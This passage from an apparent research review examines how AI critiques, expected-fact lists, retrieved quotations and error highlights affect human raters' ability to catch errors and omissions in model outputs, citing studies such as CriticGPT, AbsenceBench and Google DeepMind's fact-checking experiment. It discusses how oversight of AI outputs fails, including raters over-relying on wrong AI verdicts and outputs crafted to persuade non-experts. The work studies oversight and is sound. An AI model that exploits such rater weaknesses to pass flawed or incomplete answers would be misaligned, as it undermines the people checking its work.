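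The 24 percent is a share of the answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6 percent is a share of "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures don't show that critiques made raters four times as likely to find a flaw. Comparing them requires knowing how often CriticGPT flagged an answer. If it flagged a quarter of the answers, raters confirmed a serious problem in 24 percent of that quarter, or 6 percent of all the answers, the same as without critiques. If it flagged half, the figure would be 12 percent.

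The 24 percent figure is more useful for deciding how to use a rater's time. A rater who reviews 100 answers that CriticGPT objected to will report a serious problem in about 24 of them, compared with about 6 in 100 unselected answers. This comparison assumes that the raters were right to agree with the critiques. There were no gold labels to check their judgments against, so some of the 24 may be sound answers that a rater marked down because of a nonexistent flaw described in the critique.

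### Detecting a flaw without naming it

A model may recognize that an answer is poor but be unable to say what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues call this the gap between discrimination and critique. It limits how much critiques can help, because raters cannot check a low score the way they can check a named flaw.

They measured the gap by choosing between two answers to the same question in two ways. In the first, the model estimated the probability that each answer contained a flaw, and they kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how valid and severe the critiques were, and they kept the answer whose critique was less damaging. If the first method selects better answers on average, the model's probability estimates contain information about quality that its critiques do not convey.

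For summaries, choosing answers by the model's scores gave better results than choosing them by its critiques, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. For addition problems and multiple-choice reading questions, critiques worked better. The critique method, however, has an advantage because a person filters out the model's bad critiques. On the other hand, the model may have based some summary scores on a careless contractor's style, in which case there was no specific flaw to critique.

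In the CriticGPT study, critiques also caught bugs that scores missed. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether someone had tampered with code. Among the 10 percent of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54 percent of the time. A score and a critique can therefore each reveal flaws that the other misses.

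*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) measures this more directly. The researchers assembled five collections of long solutions in which experts had marked or described the errors. They asked language models to judge whether each solution was sound and to identify the error, then used another language model to decide whether the identified error matched the expert's. The table covers three of the collections: graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond Plus), mathematics and technical problems (TheoremQA), and medical exam questions selected to be hard for an earlier model (MedQA).

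| Collection | Model | Flawed solutions flagged | Expert's error named | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond Plus | GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| TheoremQA | GPT-4o | 82.2% | 52.2% | 28.9% |
| TheoremQA | o3-mini | 98.9% | 74.7% | 23.2% |
| MedQA | GPT-4o | 47.8% | 30.2% | 1.6% |
| MedQA | o3-mini | 78.1% | 66.2% | 0% |

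On the science questions, o3-mini flagged almost every flawed solution, but in about a third of them it did not name the error that the expert had marked. Some of these mismatches were probably reasonable disagreements. Even when the researchers gave o3-mini the correct solution alongside the flawed one, it agreed with the experts about the first error only 73.8 percent of the time. It also flagged 44.5 percent of the sound solutions, so a rater using it as a critic would often see flaws that don't exist.

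The flawed science solutions are useful examples of persuasive outputs, because experts had revised most of them to be more likely to fool a non-expert. A critique that correctly calls such a solution flawed but names the wrong step might be worse than no critique, because a rater could check that step, find nothing wrong with it and accept the solution.

People also have difficulty with such critiques. In one part of the study, Recchia and colleagues gave programmers arguments about computer code that reached the correct verdict for faulty reasons. The programmers identified the same fault as the reference explanation in only 26.4 percent of cases. Some of the mismatches may again reflect disagreement, since an argument can have several faults, but a rater cannot be expected to notice every bad reason for a correct conclusion.

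These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do much better. The collections also contain little evidence about omissions, because experts mostly attached each flaw to a particular step or sentence. A partial exception is a set of arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, where reviewers could mark a sentence as true but misleading. This would cover some missing caveats, but the results do not separate misleading sentences from false ones.

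### Where to attach a comment about an omission

CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quotation from the answer, which makes the comment easy to check when the quoted line contains the error. A missing fact has no line to quote, so the format probably suits explicit errors better than omissions, though McAleese and colleagues did not test this. They note that real bugs can be spread over many lines and hard to locate, and that they did not investigate such cases.

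Critiques in this format can still point out some omissions. In one published example, CriticGPT quotes a line that converts text into bytes and comments that there is no error handling if the conversion fails. The missing code belongs next to that line, so quoting the line is a natural way to raise the problem. A critic could point out a missing caveat in the same way, by quoting "migraine days fell from 10 to 6" and adding that the trial included only adults under 65. But the side effect missing from Summary B doesn't belong next to any particular line, so a critic that has to begin with a quotation may never mention it.

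Saunders and colleagues used a more flexible rule in part of their data collection. Contractors had to highlight words in the summary when critiquing its accuracy, and words in the source passage when critiquing its coverage. A critic that followed this rule could quote the line in the trial report about the 24 people who fainted, and the rater could immediately see what the summary lacked. The rule would not help with an answer that has no source text, unless the critic could find the missing evidence elsewhere.

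Adding quotations to critiques may save raters time without helping them find more flaws. When Saunders and colleagues retrained their model to support each critique with quotations from the passage or the summary, raters found no more flaws than with the critiques alone but finished almost a minute sooner. Highlighting the longest strings of words shared by the critique and the text saved nearly as much time.

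### More recent trials

Raters who start from a model's comments may look less carefully at everything else. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a controlled experiment in which 29 developers reviewed programs with planted issues, some working alone and some starting from a review by ChatGPT. Those who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89 percent of the issues it raised but found no more high-severity issues than those who worked alone.

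The reviews also affected where developers looked. Those who worked alone commented on widely varying parts of the code, while those with a review concentrated on the places it pointed to. This happened both with ChatGPT's reviews and with reviews that listed every issue. It would be harmless if the review were complete, but an incomplete review could make raters less likely to find an omission that the critic had missed, since neither the output nor the critique would point to it.

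Trials inside companies have mostly recorded developers' opinions. At Ericsson, eight developers completed a first survey on model-written reviews of ten pieces of code, and *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports complaints that some reviews were irrelevant or completely incorrect. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at WirelessCar in Sweden, where developers generally preferred getting the model's review at the start to having to request it, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Providing the review at the start may be riskier if it narrows a developer's attention, but a survey of preferences cannot show whether it is.

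Two studies from 2025 tested related ways of helping people to judge a model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which people knew that a model was usually but not always right. The simple aids it tested did not help overall, although arguments for both answers did help when the model was wrong. A reanalysis of earlier, more favourable results suggests that they depended partly on people knowing things that the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Critiques of summaries may be less affected by this problem, because the rater can compare each comment with the source. Raters of open-ended answers have no such source to check, so to notice a missing study, for example, they would have to know more than the output reveals.

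In the other study, *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judged critiques of critiques. The paper proposes that this can help because each level gives people a structured comparison to make and moves their attention from details to general principles. That could make it easier to reject an invented flaw. It seems less promising for omissions, because if the first critique does not mention the missing fact, a second critique focused on the first may not either.

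*ExCritique* (2026) tested a visual tool for reviewing large numbers of AI-written explanations. Participants identified more problematic explanations than with a baseline tool, even in a short session. The gain came from a better display rather than model-written critiques, so it does not show whether a current critic would improve on the 2022 and 2024 results. A stronger critic would probably detect more omissions than Saunders's model did. To find out whether raters benefit, researchers could repeat Saunders's experiment with a current model, record detection rates for omissions and errors separately, and include enough sound summaries to measure false alarms.

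## Does a list of expected facts make omissions easier to find?

Language models find more omissions when they check an output against a list of facts than when they are simply asked whether anything is missing. Even with a list, they miss most omissions. The main experiments tested models, not human raters. Somebody also has to decide which facts belong on the list, and nobody will look for the ones left off.

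The open-ended question "Is anything missing?" is hard for both an AI assistant and a human rater because a missing fact leaves no sentence to check.

### Deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, then asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. The task is so simple that a short program comparing the two versions line by line would get every answer right.

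The models did not reliably identify the deleted lines. Their scores combine how many deleted lines they listed with how many lines they wrongly listed as deleted, and 100 is perfect. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0. No model scored above 40 on the code.

Fu and colleagues also inserted text from a Harry Potter dataset into the poems and code and asked three of the models to find it. The models scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code, compared with 29.0 to 73.5 for deletions in the same kinds of document. The insertions were unusually easy to spot because Harry Potter text stands out in a computer program, so the gap between detecting additions and deletions is probably smaller when the additions are more ordinary.

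In another test, the researchers inserted the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. The researchers' explanation is that these models use attention, weighing how relevant each piece of the input is to the next piece of output, and a deleted line leaves nothing to weigh. This evidence is indirect, because the markers also show the number and location of the gaps, which would help any reader.

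These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. But Fu and colleagues warn that even a perfect score would not show that a model can handle omissions in general. Their test supplies the complete original and covers only deleted text, not missing reasoning or evidence.

### Clinical notes with one flaw

Fox and colleagues tested a more realistic task with their paired clinical notes, using 495 of the 500 pairs in the main tests. For each consultation, a model listed the facts in the transcript, other models checked the list, and a model corrected a clinician's note until it matched the list. Removing a fact completely to create a flawed version was difficult, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed a check by other models. The rest failed mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

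They tried eight designs for an LLM judge, covering every combination of three choices:

- whether the judge checks only that the transcript supports the note, or also that the note is complete
- whether it answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10
- whether the researchers ask it once, or ask eight times and combine the answers

The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the correct one, plus half the share of ties. In one design, the judge scored the note with the omission lower in 27 percent of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63 percent. Paired discrimination was therefore 0.27 + 0.63/2, or about 0.585, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

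The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. In practice, a judge sees one note without a correct version beside it, and the designs were of little use in that setting. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the correct ones.

Changing the instructions made little difference. The instructions for one judge that the researchers' company uses originally included the line "Omissions are NOT errors", and removing it did not help. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised the share of notes with such omissions that the judge flagged from 13.1 to 25.6 percent. The judge also flagged 12.1 percent of correct notes, the same share as before. The researchers also used a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the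 versions that score better, but the improvements disappeared on new notes.

The judges in these tests had to answer briefly and without extended reasoning. When Fox and colleagues let one of the plain designs reason at length, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the notes. The near-chance results therefore partly reflect these limits, although the gap between omissions and other flaws remained.

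### From one question to forty

The method that helped most was to replace the open question with a series of narrow ones:

1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the clinically important facts. It finds about 39 per consultation.
2. A model removes duplicates and facts that the transcript does not support, then grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is fully present, partly present or absent. Any fact marked absent gets a second check.
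4. A fixed rule flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

A second method puts the procedure in a single prompt, which tells the model to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. The prompt-rewriting program produced this prompt, which worked well only when the researchers let the model reason.

The table compares these methods with some of the judges that had no list. The last column is d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, calculated here from the published rates.

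| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the scored designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
| Yes-or-no design that also checks completeness, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.3 |
| Separate steps, as above | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| List and check in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a plain scoring prompt | 19.9% | 2.1% | 1.2 |

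The two list methods have almost the same d′, so the single prompt flags more omissions mainly because it has a lower threshold. It also costs only about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps. However, the separate steps identify the fact that appears to be missing, while the single prompt returns only a score. The percentages are shares of notes flagged, so some notes may have been flagged for something other than the removed fact.

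The last row of the table weakens the case for lists. The first four rows use judges from one GPT family, and a plain Gemini judge did about as well as either list method. A list still helped when Fox and colleagues tested Gemini with and without one on a smaller set of notes, but less than the GPT results suggest. Gemini flagged 22.1 percent of the notes with an omission when it checked fact by fact, and 16.5 percent as a plain judge. It flagged 2.1 percent of the correct notes either way.

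Adding a list of expected facts to a judge's prompt, while still asking for one overall score, raised paired discrimination from 0.57 to 0.63. Also asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79, so the list alone accounts for about a quarter of the gain.

How the verdicts are combined also affects how many omissions are caught. Correct notes contained 95.3 percent of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9 percent. One missing fact out of 38 lowers a note's share by only 2.6 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between notes. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1 percent, a threshold on this share caught 7.6 percent of the notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6 percent. A rubric that adds up points for each item has the same weakness, since an answer can omit a critical fact and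 still receive a high total.

### The list applied to the migraine trial

Suppose that somebody draws up a list from the migraine report for a patient, before seeing any of the three summaries.

| Fact | Importance | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participants were under 65 | Critical | Present | Present | Present |
| Migraine days fell from 10 to 6 on the drug and from 10 to 8 on the placebo | Critical | Wrong figure | Present | Present |
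| 24 people fainted on the drug, 3 on the placebo | Critical | Present | Absent | Present |
| Days off work fell equally in both groups | Supporting | Present | Present | Absent |
| Each group had 200 members | Peripheral | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The rule flags Summary B because a critical fact is missing. It should also flag Summary A, which lacks the correct figure, but a checker that looks only for the topic might mark the fact as present. In one of Fox's tests, the rule flagged only 3 of 20 notes with added or altered content.

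Summary C passes even though it gives selective evidence. Flagging notes for missing supporting facts as well would catch it. In Fox's notes, this change raised detection from 24.6 to 59.0 percent, but it also raised false alarms from 2.7 to 35.7 percent because good notes often leave out supporting facts.

The result for days off work matters more than usual here because it bears on the claim in Summary C that the drug "eases the burden of migraine". The list's writer had not seen that claim and so could not have considered it when grading the fact. To catch selective evidence, a rater could recheck the list after reading the output and ask which missing facts count against the output's conclusion.

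Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, add up weights instead of applying a rule. They use a language model to list the facts in a conversation between a doctor and a patient, find those missing from a summary and grade their importance to the diagnosis. A critical fact counts 1, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1. The total is

score = sum over omitted facts of max(importance, uniqueness)

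Uniqueness keeps facts from being discounted when they seem trivial but are the only clue to an unlikely diagnosis. The model groups facts that support or count against a possible diagnosis for the same underlying reason, and each fact in a group of n has a uniqueness of 1/n. If three symptoms all point to inflammation, each has a uniqueness of 1/3, because a doctor who missed one could still recognize the inflammation from the other two. If eating lettuce is the only clue to a Listeria infection, it has a uniqueness of 1.

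The migraine summaries involve no diagnosis, so only importance applies. For the patient, Summary B scores 1 for the fainting and 0.1 for the group sizes, or 1.1 in total. Summary C scores 0.5 + 0.1, or 0.6 in total. An employer who cares about sick leave might rate the result for days off work as critical and the fainting as "other". Summary B would then score 0.2 and Summary C 1.1, which reverses their order.

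Automatic methods can detect omissions without a list. In *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025) represent words as sets of numbers and use anomaly detection, which requires far less computing power than a large model. They report satisfactory results on French medical texts.

### What the list method misses

The hardest cases for Fox's methods were notes that omitted a fact from its main place but mentioned it elsewhere. The separate steps flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged 4. For example, a migraine leaflet might leave fainting out of its section on side effects but say, in its advice on driving, that anyone who has fainted should not drive. A check for fainting would find the word and mark the fact as present, but a patient who read only the side effects would miss it. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in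 the whole collection, the remaining mention was under a different heading. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but have not tested this.

A list of expected facts is also poor at detecting invented content, because adding a false sentence to a note removes none of those facts. Scored by the share of facts present, the separate steps had a paired discrimination of 0.66 on added or altered content, lower than any of the eight plain designs. The single prompt scored 0.98. Anyone who uses the separate steps would need another check for errors.

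Performance also changed on real notes from commercial AI scribes. The separate steps flagged 51.7 percent of notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4 percent of notes in which an earlier review had confirmed no problem. The single prompt flagged 85.1 and 44.2 percent, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be omissions that the review missed. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2 and 5.2 percent of the same two groups.

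The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, the evaluation-tools company where the study took place. The researchers designed the separate-steps method themselves. Fox was also the physician who checked the benchmark and compared the judges' verdicts. He reviewed ten cases where the separate steps and the best plain judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict was which, and sided with the separate steps in all ten. The researchers have published the benchmark's notes, prompts and judgments, so others can repeat the tests.

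A more serious concern is that the benchmark and the method both start by listing facts from a transcript, so the facts omitted in the benchmark are the kind that such a list would contain. A simpler list method with different prompts achieved similar paired discrimination, which suggests that the result does not depend on the researchers' wording. But that method also starts from the transcript's facts. A better test would use omissions that clinicians identified without a list.

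### Would a list help human raters?

Fox and colleagues did not give their lists to human reviewers, so their results cannot show whether a physician would miss fewer flaws with one. A list would probably help somewhat, because the rater would only have to notice what is missing from the output. Without a list, the rater also has to work out what the output should contain and remember it.

The experiments with models suggest that the form of the list could matter. A rater who has to record a verdict on each fact might find more omissions than one who only has the list open beside the output. The same may be true of checklists and expert rubrics, which often combine required facts with other standards, such as clarity.

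In the validation of MED-OMIT, three doctors each reviewed 20 conversations and together judged 330 facts one by one. They recorded whether the summary included each fact fully, partly or not at all, and how much its omission would affect the diagnosis. Schumacher and colleagues report broad agreement between the doctors and the model. They did not include a comparison with doctors who reviewed summaries without a list, so the study does not measure how much the list helped. The doctors also judged only facts that the model had listed, so the study does not measure how often the model overlooked one.

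Checking 38 facts at ten seconds each would take more than six minutes, which is a lot for a rater who is paid per item. A model could do the checking and show the rater only the critical facts that seem to be absent, which would be a form of critique. Fox's separate steps flagged 45 of the real notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of those a flag named the omission that the earlier review had confirmed. The researchers matched flags to omissions by their wording, so the count of 34 is approximate.

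### Comparing several outputs

Raters can also get expected facts by asking several models the same question. If one answer mentions fainting and another doesn't, comparing them helps a rater notice the omission without a prepared list. Raters who compare two outputs for RLHF already get some of this help.

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested such comparisons with 15 blind or low-vision people who regularly used AI descriptions of images. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims. For some images they received one description, for others a list of nine from three models, and for others a combined version of the nine with a summary of where the descriptions agreed and disagreed.

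| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reported per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or speculative claims correctly identified, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims wrongly reported, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |

Participants reported 4.9 times as many claims with the combined version as with a single description, without a larger share of mistakes. But nine descriptions also contain more unreliable claims than one. Chen and colleagues do not report what share of the available false claims participants found, so part of the increase may be because there were more to find.

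The study did not score omissions, and it classified comments like "I feel like something's missing" as irrelevant. Participants still paid attention to missing details. When given one description, they made 13 of their 24 reports because it lacked detail. One person complained that the description of a medicine left out the dosage. When they were given several descriptions, almost all their reports were about differences between them.

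Comparing descriptions revealed some omissions. One participant learned from a single model that a dragonfly in a photograph was out of focus, and thought he would have missed this if he had used only ChatGPT. However, participants often distrusted a detail that appeared in only one or two descriptions. One reported a correct detail about Romania on a map as unreliable because some models had not mentioned it. If only one of nine descriptions includes a fact, that description may be wrong or the other eight may be incomplete, and these participants could not see the image to find out. A rater with the source document could check, so comparison may be more useful to people rating summaries than it was to these participants.

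Several models can also leave out the same fact, particularly if they were trained on similar texts. Their outputs then agree, which could make a rater more confident that nothing is missing.

### Who decides what belongs on the list?

Deciding which facts matter is harder than finding them. When two language models graded the importance of the same details without written guidance, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two other models reached 0.66 with a written rubric, but they graded a different set of details. Fox later regraded ten facts that the separate steps had treated as critical. He called only one critical at first and six after looking at more of the context, but he considered all ten clinically relevant.

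A list that is too long produces false alarms. The simpler method that Fox and colleagues tested listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that did not fully cover all of them. It flagged 98.7 percent of the correct notes. A human rater with such a list might report dozens of trivial omissions, or learn to ignore the list.

If the list is too short, some omissions go unchecked. In a test on invented consultations, 27 of the model's 30 lists passed an audit, and those 27 included 646 of the 650 facts that the human authors had written down. Real recordings were harder. With the first version of the instructions, 19 of 57 lists still had significant problems after one revision, some because the model had turned garbled speech into definite facts. After changes to the procedure, the number with significant problems fell to 4 of 57.

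An incomplete list could also make raters less careful. Like the developers who started from ChatGPT's code reviews, a rater who has checked every item may not look much further. Asking raters to look for anything important missing from the list might reduce this risk, but it brings back the open-ended search that the list was meant to replace.

Seeing the output first can also affect what a person or model puts on the list. Someone who has just read Summary B may list what it covers and overlook the fainting too. Fox's method avoids this by making the list from the transcript alone. This might also help with persuasive outputs, since their wording cannot influence a list that already exists, but none of these experiments tested outputs written to persuade.

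Even a complete list of the source's facts will miss evidence that the source doesn't mention. A list made from the new migraine report would not include the earlier, larger trial that found no benefit, so an answer could pass every check and still omit that trial. A specialist who knows the trial could add it, or someone could search the literature before writing the list. If the list comes only from documents the answer cites, whoever chose those documents also decided which evidence the rater will look for.

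## Does showing or highlighting evidence help raters?

An assistant can also show raters evidence and leave the judgement to them. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, search results with selected quotations made raters somewhat more accurate at checking single sentences, without the over-reliance that an AI verdict caused. In translation, marking suspect words leads raters to report more errors. None of the experiments in this section measured how many omissions raters found.

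There are three aids to compare, and they direct the rater's attention to different places:

- Retrieved evidence consists of passages from elsewhere, which the assistant displays beside the output. For Summary B of the migraine trial, it might display the report's line about fainting.
- Marks on the output highlight words that may be wrong, such as the figure 4 in Summary A.
- Marks on the source highlight its important passages. If the line about fainting stands out in the trial report, the rater can look for it in the summary.

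Retrieved evidence and marks on the source can show raters information that the output lacks, but raters still have to notice that it is missing. Marks on the output normally can't point to missing information.

### Checking one sentence at a time

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters saw the user's prompt and the whole answer, but judged the accuracy of only one sentence, and could search the web. The gold label was the majority verdict of three people specially trained in fact-checking.

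The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to work in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for information that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. It copies the most relevant quotations from the search results, word for word.
4. It explains whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotations.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence.

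The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. They measured confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 valid runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was about 0.61.

The AI's verdicts were right for 87.7 percent of the sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for individual raters working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, only 60.5 percent of its verdicts were right, and unaided raters did better. Jain and colleagues therefore focused on these sentences when they compared ways of presenting the AI's work.

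The experiment had ten conditions, each with a separate group of about 72 raters on average. One group had no assistant. Another saw only the search results, and a third also saw the selected quotations. Six groups saw different combinations of the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence, and those shown the reasoning also saw the quotations. The last group saw two complete outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

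Only the raters who saw both search results and quotations were significantly more accurate than the unaided raters, at 73.3 percent against 67.3 percent. Raters who saw only search results were right 68.7 percent of the time, and those who saw opposing arguments 64.9 percent. (One chart caption in the paper gives the unaided figure as 69.3 percent, but 67.3 appears in the statistical results and fits the breakdown below.)

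The improvement may have come from selecting quotations, since raters who had only the search results hardly improved, even though they spent the most time per sentence. But the difference between the groups with and without quotations was not statistically significant.

The gain from quotations is also less certain than it looks. Its p-value was 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of assistance with the unaided group. If none of them had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be roughly one in five. In a related experiment where raters could earn a bonus for accuracy, those without help were right 68.9 percent of the time and those with search results and quotations 72.4 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. A modest benefit is plausible, but one significant result does not firmly establish it.

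### Why the verdict caused over-reliance

The effect of the AI's reasoning and verdict depended on whether the verdict was right. The table gives the share of correct judgements on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The figure of about 45 percent is calculated from the other two in its row.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
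| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The quotations raised raters' accuracy by 8 points when the AI's verdict was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was 2.5 points higher than without help, which could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they scored about 16 points lower than raters with no assistant. Raters also did significantly worse on the sentences the AI got wrong when they saw its verdict and a confidence score without the reasoning. The drop was smaller and not statistically significant when they saw only the verdict or only the reasoning.

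A likely reason is that raters who see only quotations have to decide what they imply about the sentence, while raters who see a verdict with cited reasons can agree with it more easily than they can check it. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that evidence without conclusions makes raters think the question through. Another possible reason is that the quotations may be sound even when the verdict is wrong. The mistake is then in the reasoning, which raters who see only the quotations never encounter. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

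Raters still over-relied on the assistant's verdicts even though the interface labelled each one as a prediction that could be incorrect, the instructions included a warning that the assistant made mistakes, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

The choice of sentences also affects which aid gives the higher average. On these 280, the AI was wrong about 40 percent of the time, so raters who trusted it were often wrong too. If raters responded the same way on other sentences, showing the reasoning and verdict would give a higher average than showing quotations once the AI was right about three-quarters of the time. That average would not show how often raters accepted the AI's remaining mistakes.

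### An earlier comparison

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found much the same pattern with an older model, GPT-3.5. They asked 80 crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups, to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool a fact-checker, and half were false. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. A third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT, based on the same paragraphs, of why the claim was true or false.

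Overall accuracy was 59 percent without help, 73 percent with the paragraphs and 74 percent with the explanation. The breakdown of these figures shows that the explanation was not the better aid, although raters who had it took only about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for those with the paragraphs.

| What raters saw | ChatGPT's answer right | ChatGPT's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
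| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Raters who accepted wrong explanations often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT. Also showing raters the paragraphs did little to prevent this. Raters who saw both the explanation and the paragraphs took slightly longer than those who saw only the paragraphs, so they probably read the paragraphs, but they still did worse when ChatGPT was wrong. With 16 people per group, the size of this effect is uncertain, but the effect is consistent with the later result at Google DeepMind.

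The claims resemble persuasive outputs because people wrote them to deceive, so evidence helped raters judge at least some text of this kind. However, the writers could not revise a claim after seeing which paragraphs the rater would get, and each claim was only about a sentence long.

### Sending only the doubtful sentences to raters

Jain and colleagues also combined the AI's verdicts with those of the raters. They accepted the AI's verdict on the 1,638 sentences where its confidence was above 0.62, and used the raters' majority verdict on the other 280. The overall result then follows from the two parts:

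- On the 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 1,513 times.
- On the 280, unaided raters were right 71.3 percent of the time, or about 200 times. The total is about 1,713 out of 1,918, or 89.3 percent.
- With search results and quotations, raters were right on 84.5 percent of the 280, or about 237. This brings the total to about 1,750, and the published accuracy to 91.3 percent.

Both results are better than the AI's 87.7 percent. Routing works because the AI's confidence shows where its verdicts are weak, and because people and the AI do not find exactly the same sentences difficult.

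The extra two points from quotations are less certain. The researchers collected the aided ratings later, without a concurrent unaided group, from a pool that included people who had already practised the task. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice, and the benefit had faded when they later compared experienced raters with and without quotations. They also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they used to report the results, so routing would probably perform slightly worse on new sentences.

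None of these figures covers omissions from a whole answer. Raters judged a single sentence and counted a claim as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it. A rater who noticed that the answer had left out a serious side effect could not record this in the accuracy rating. Quotations might have revealed a missing caveat, such as that a drug trial included only people under 65, but raters could still mark a sentence accurate if it was true without the caveat.

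Routing could even make omissions harder to catch. A good fact-checking model would confidently approve every sentence of Summary B, so no rater would see it. To avoid this, developers would need a separate measure of confidence that an answer is complete, but models judge completeness much less well than accuracy, as they did with Fox's clinical notes.

### Marks on suspect words

Researchers have tested marks on the output most thoroughly in machine translation, where raters often highlight individual errors before scoring a translation. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 mark possible errors first. They wanted it to mark too much rather than too little, because deleting a false mark is quicker than searching for a missed error. Professional translators then corrected the marks on English-to-German translations and scored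 each passage from 0 to 100.

When translators saw errors marked by GPT-4, they reported 1.63 errors per passage instead of 0.45 and took slightly less time. But GPT-4 had already marked 1.51 errors per passage, and the study had no gold labels to show how many of those were real. Translators also agreed more closely with each other, but this would be expected even if the marks were wrong, because they all started from the same ones.

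The planted errors give a better test. The researchers replaced a few words with nonsense, so that "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" ended in "squirrels are never", and made sure the AI had left the nonsense unmarked. Translators with AI marks highlighted it in 71 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent for those without them. However, they scored the damaged translation below the intact one in only 76 percent of cases, compared with 86 percent for unaided translators. Unaided translators had evidently noticed many errors that they did not highlight. The AI's marks may have led translators to highlight more of the errors they noticed without helping them notice more.

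Raters accepted 84 percent of the AI's marks in the document just before one with a planted error and 73 percent in the document just after, which suggests that an obvious miss made them more sceptical.

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) studied a similar procedure at Google with two AI systems that marked far fewer errors than people did. Professional translators left slightly less than half of the AI's marks unchanged. For every 100 errors the AI had marked, they added 174 in Chinese-to-English translations and 202 in English-to-German ones, so starting from an incomplete set of marks did not stop them from searching further.

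Riley and colleagues also planted false marks on words that three earlier raters had considered correct. Translators left 12.8 percent of these marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8 percent for English to German. A few translators accounted for much of this, including one who kept 78.8 percent. The false marks were mixed in with another rater's marks, and translators did not know where any mark came from, so these figures measure trust in existing marks in general, not in AI.

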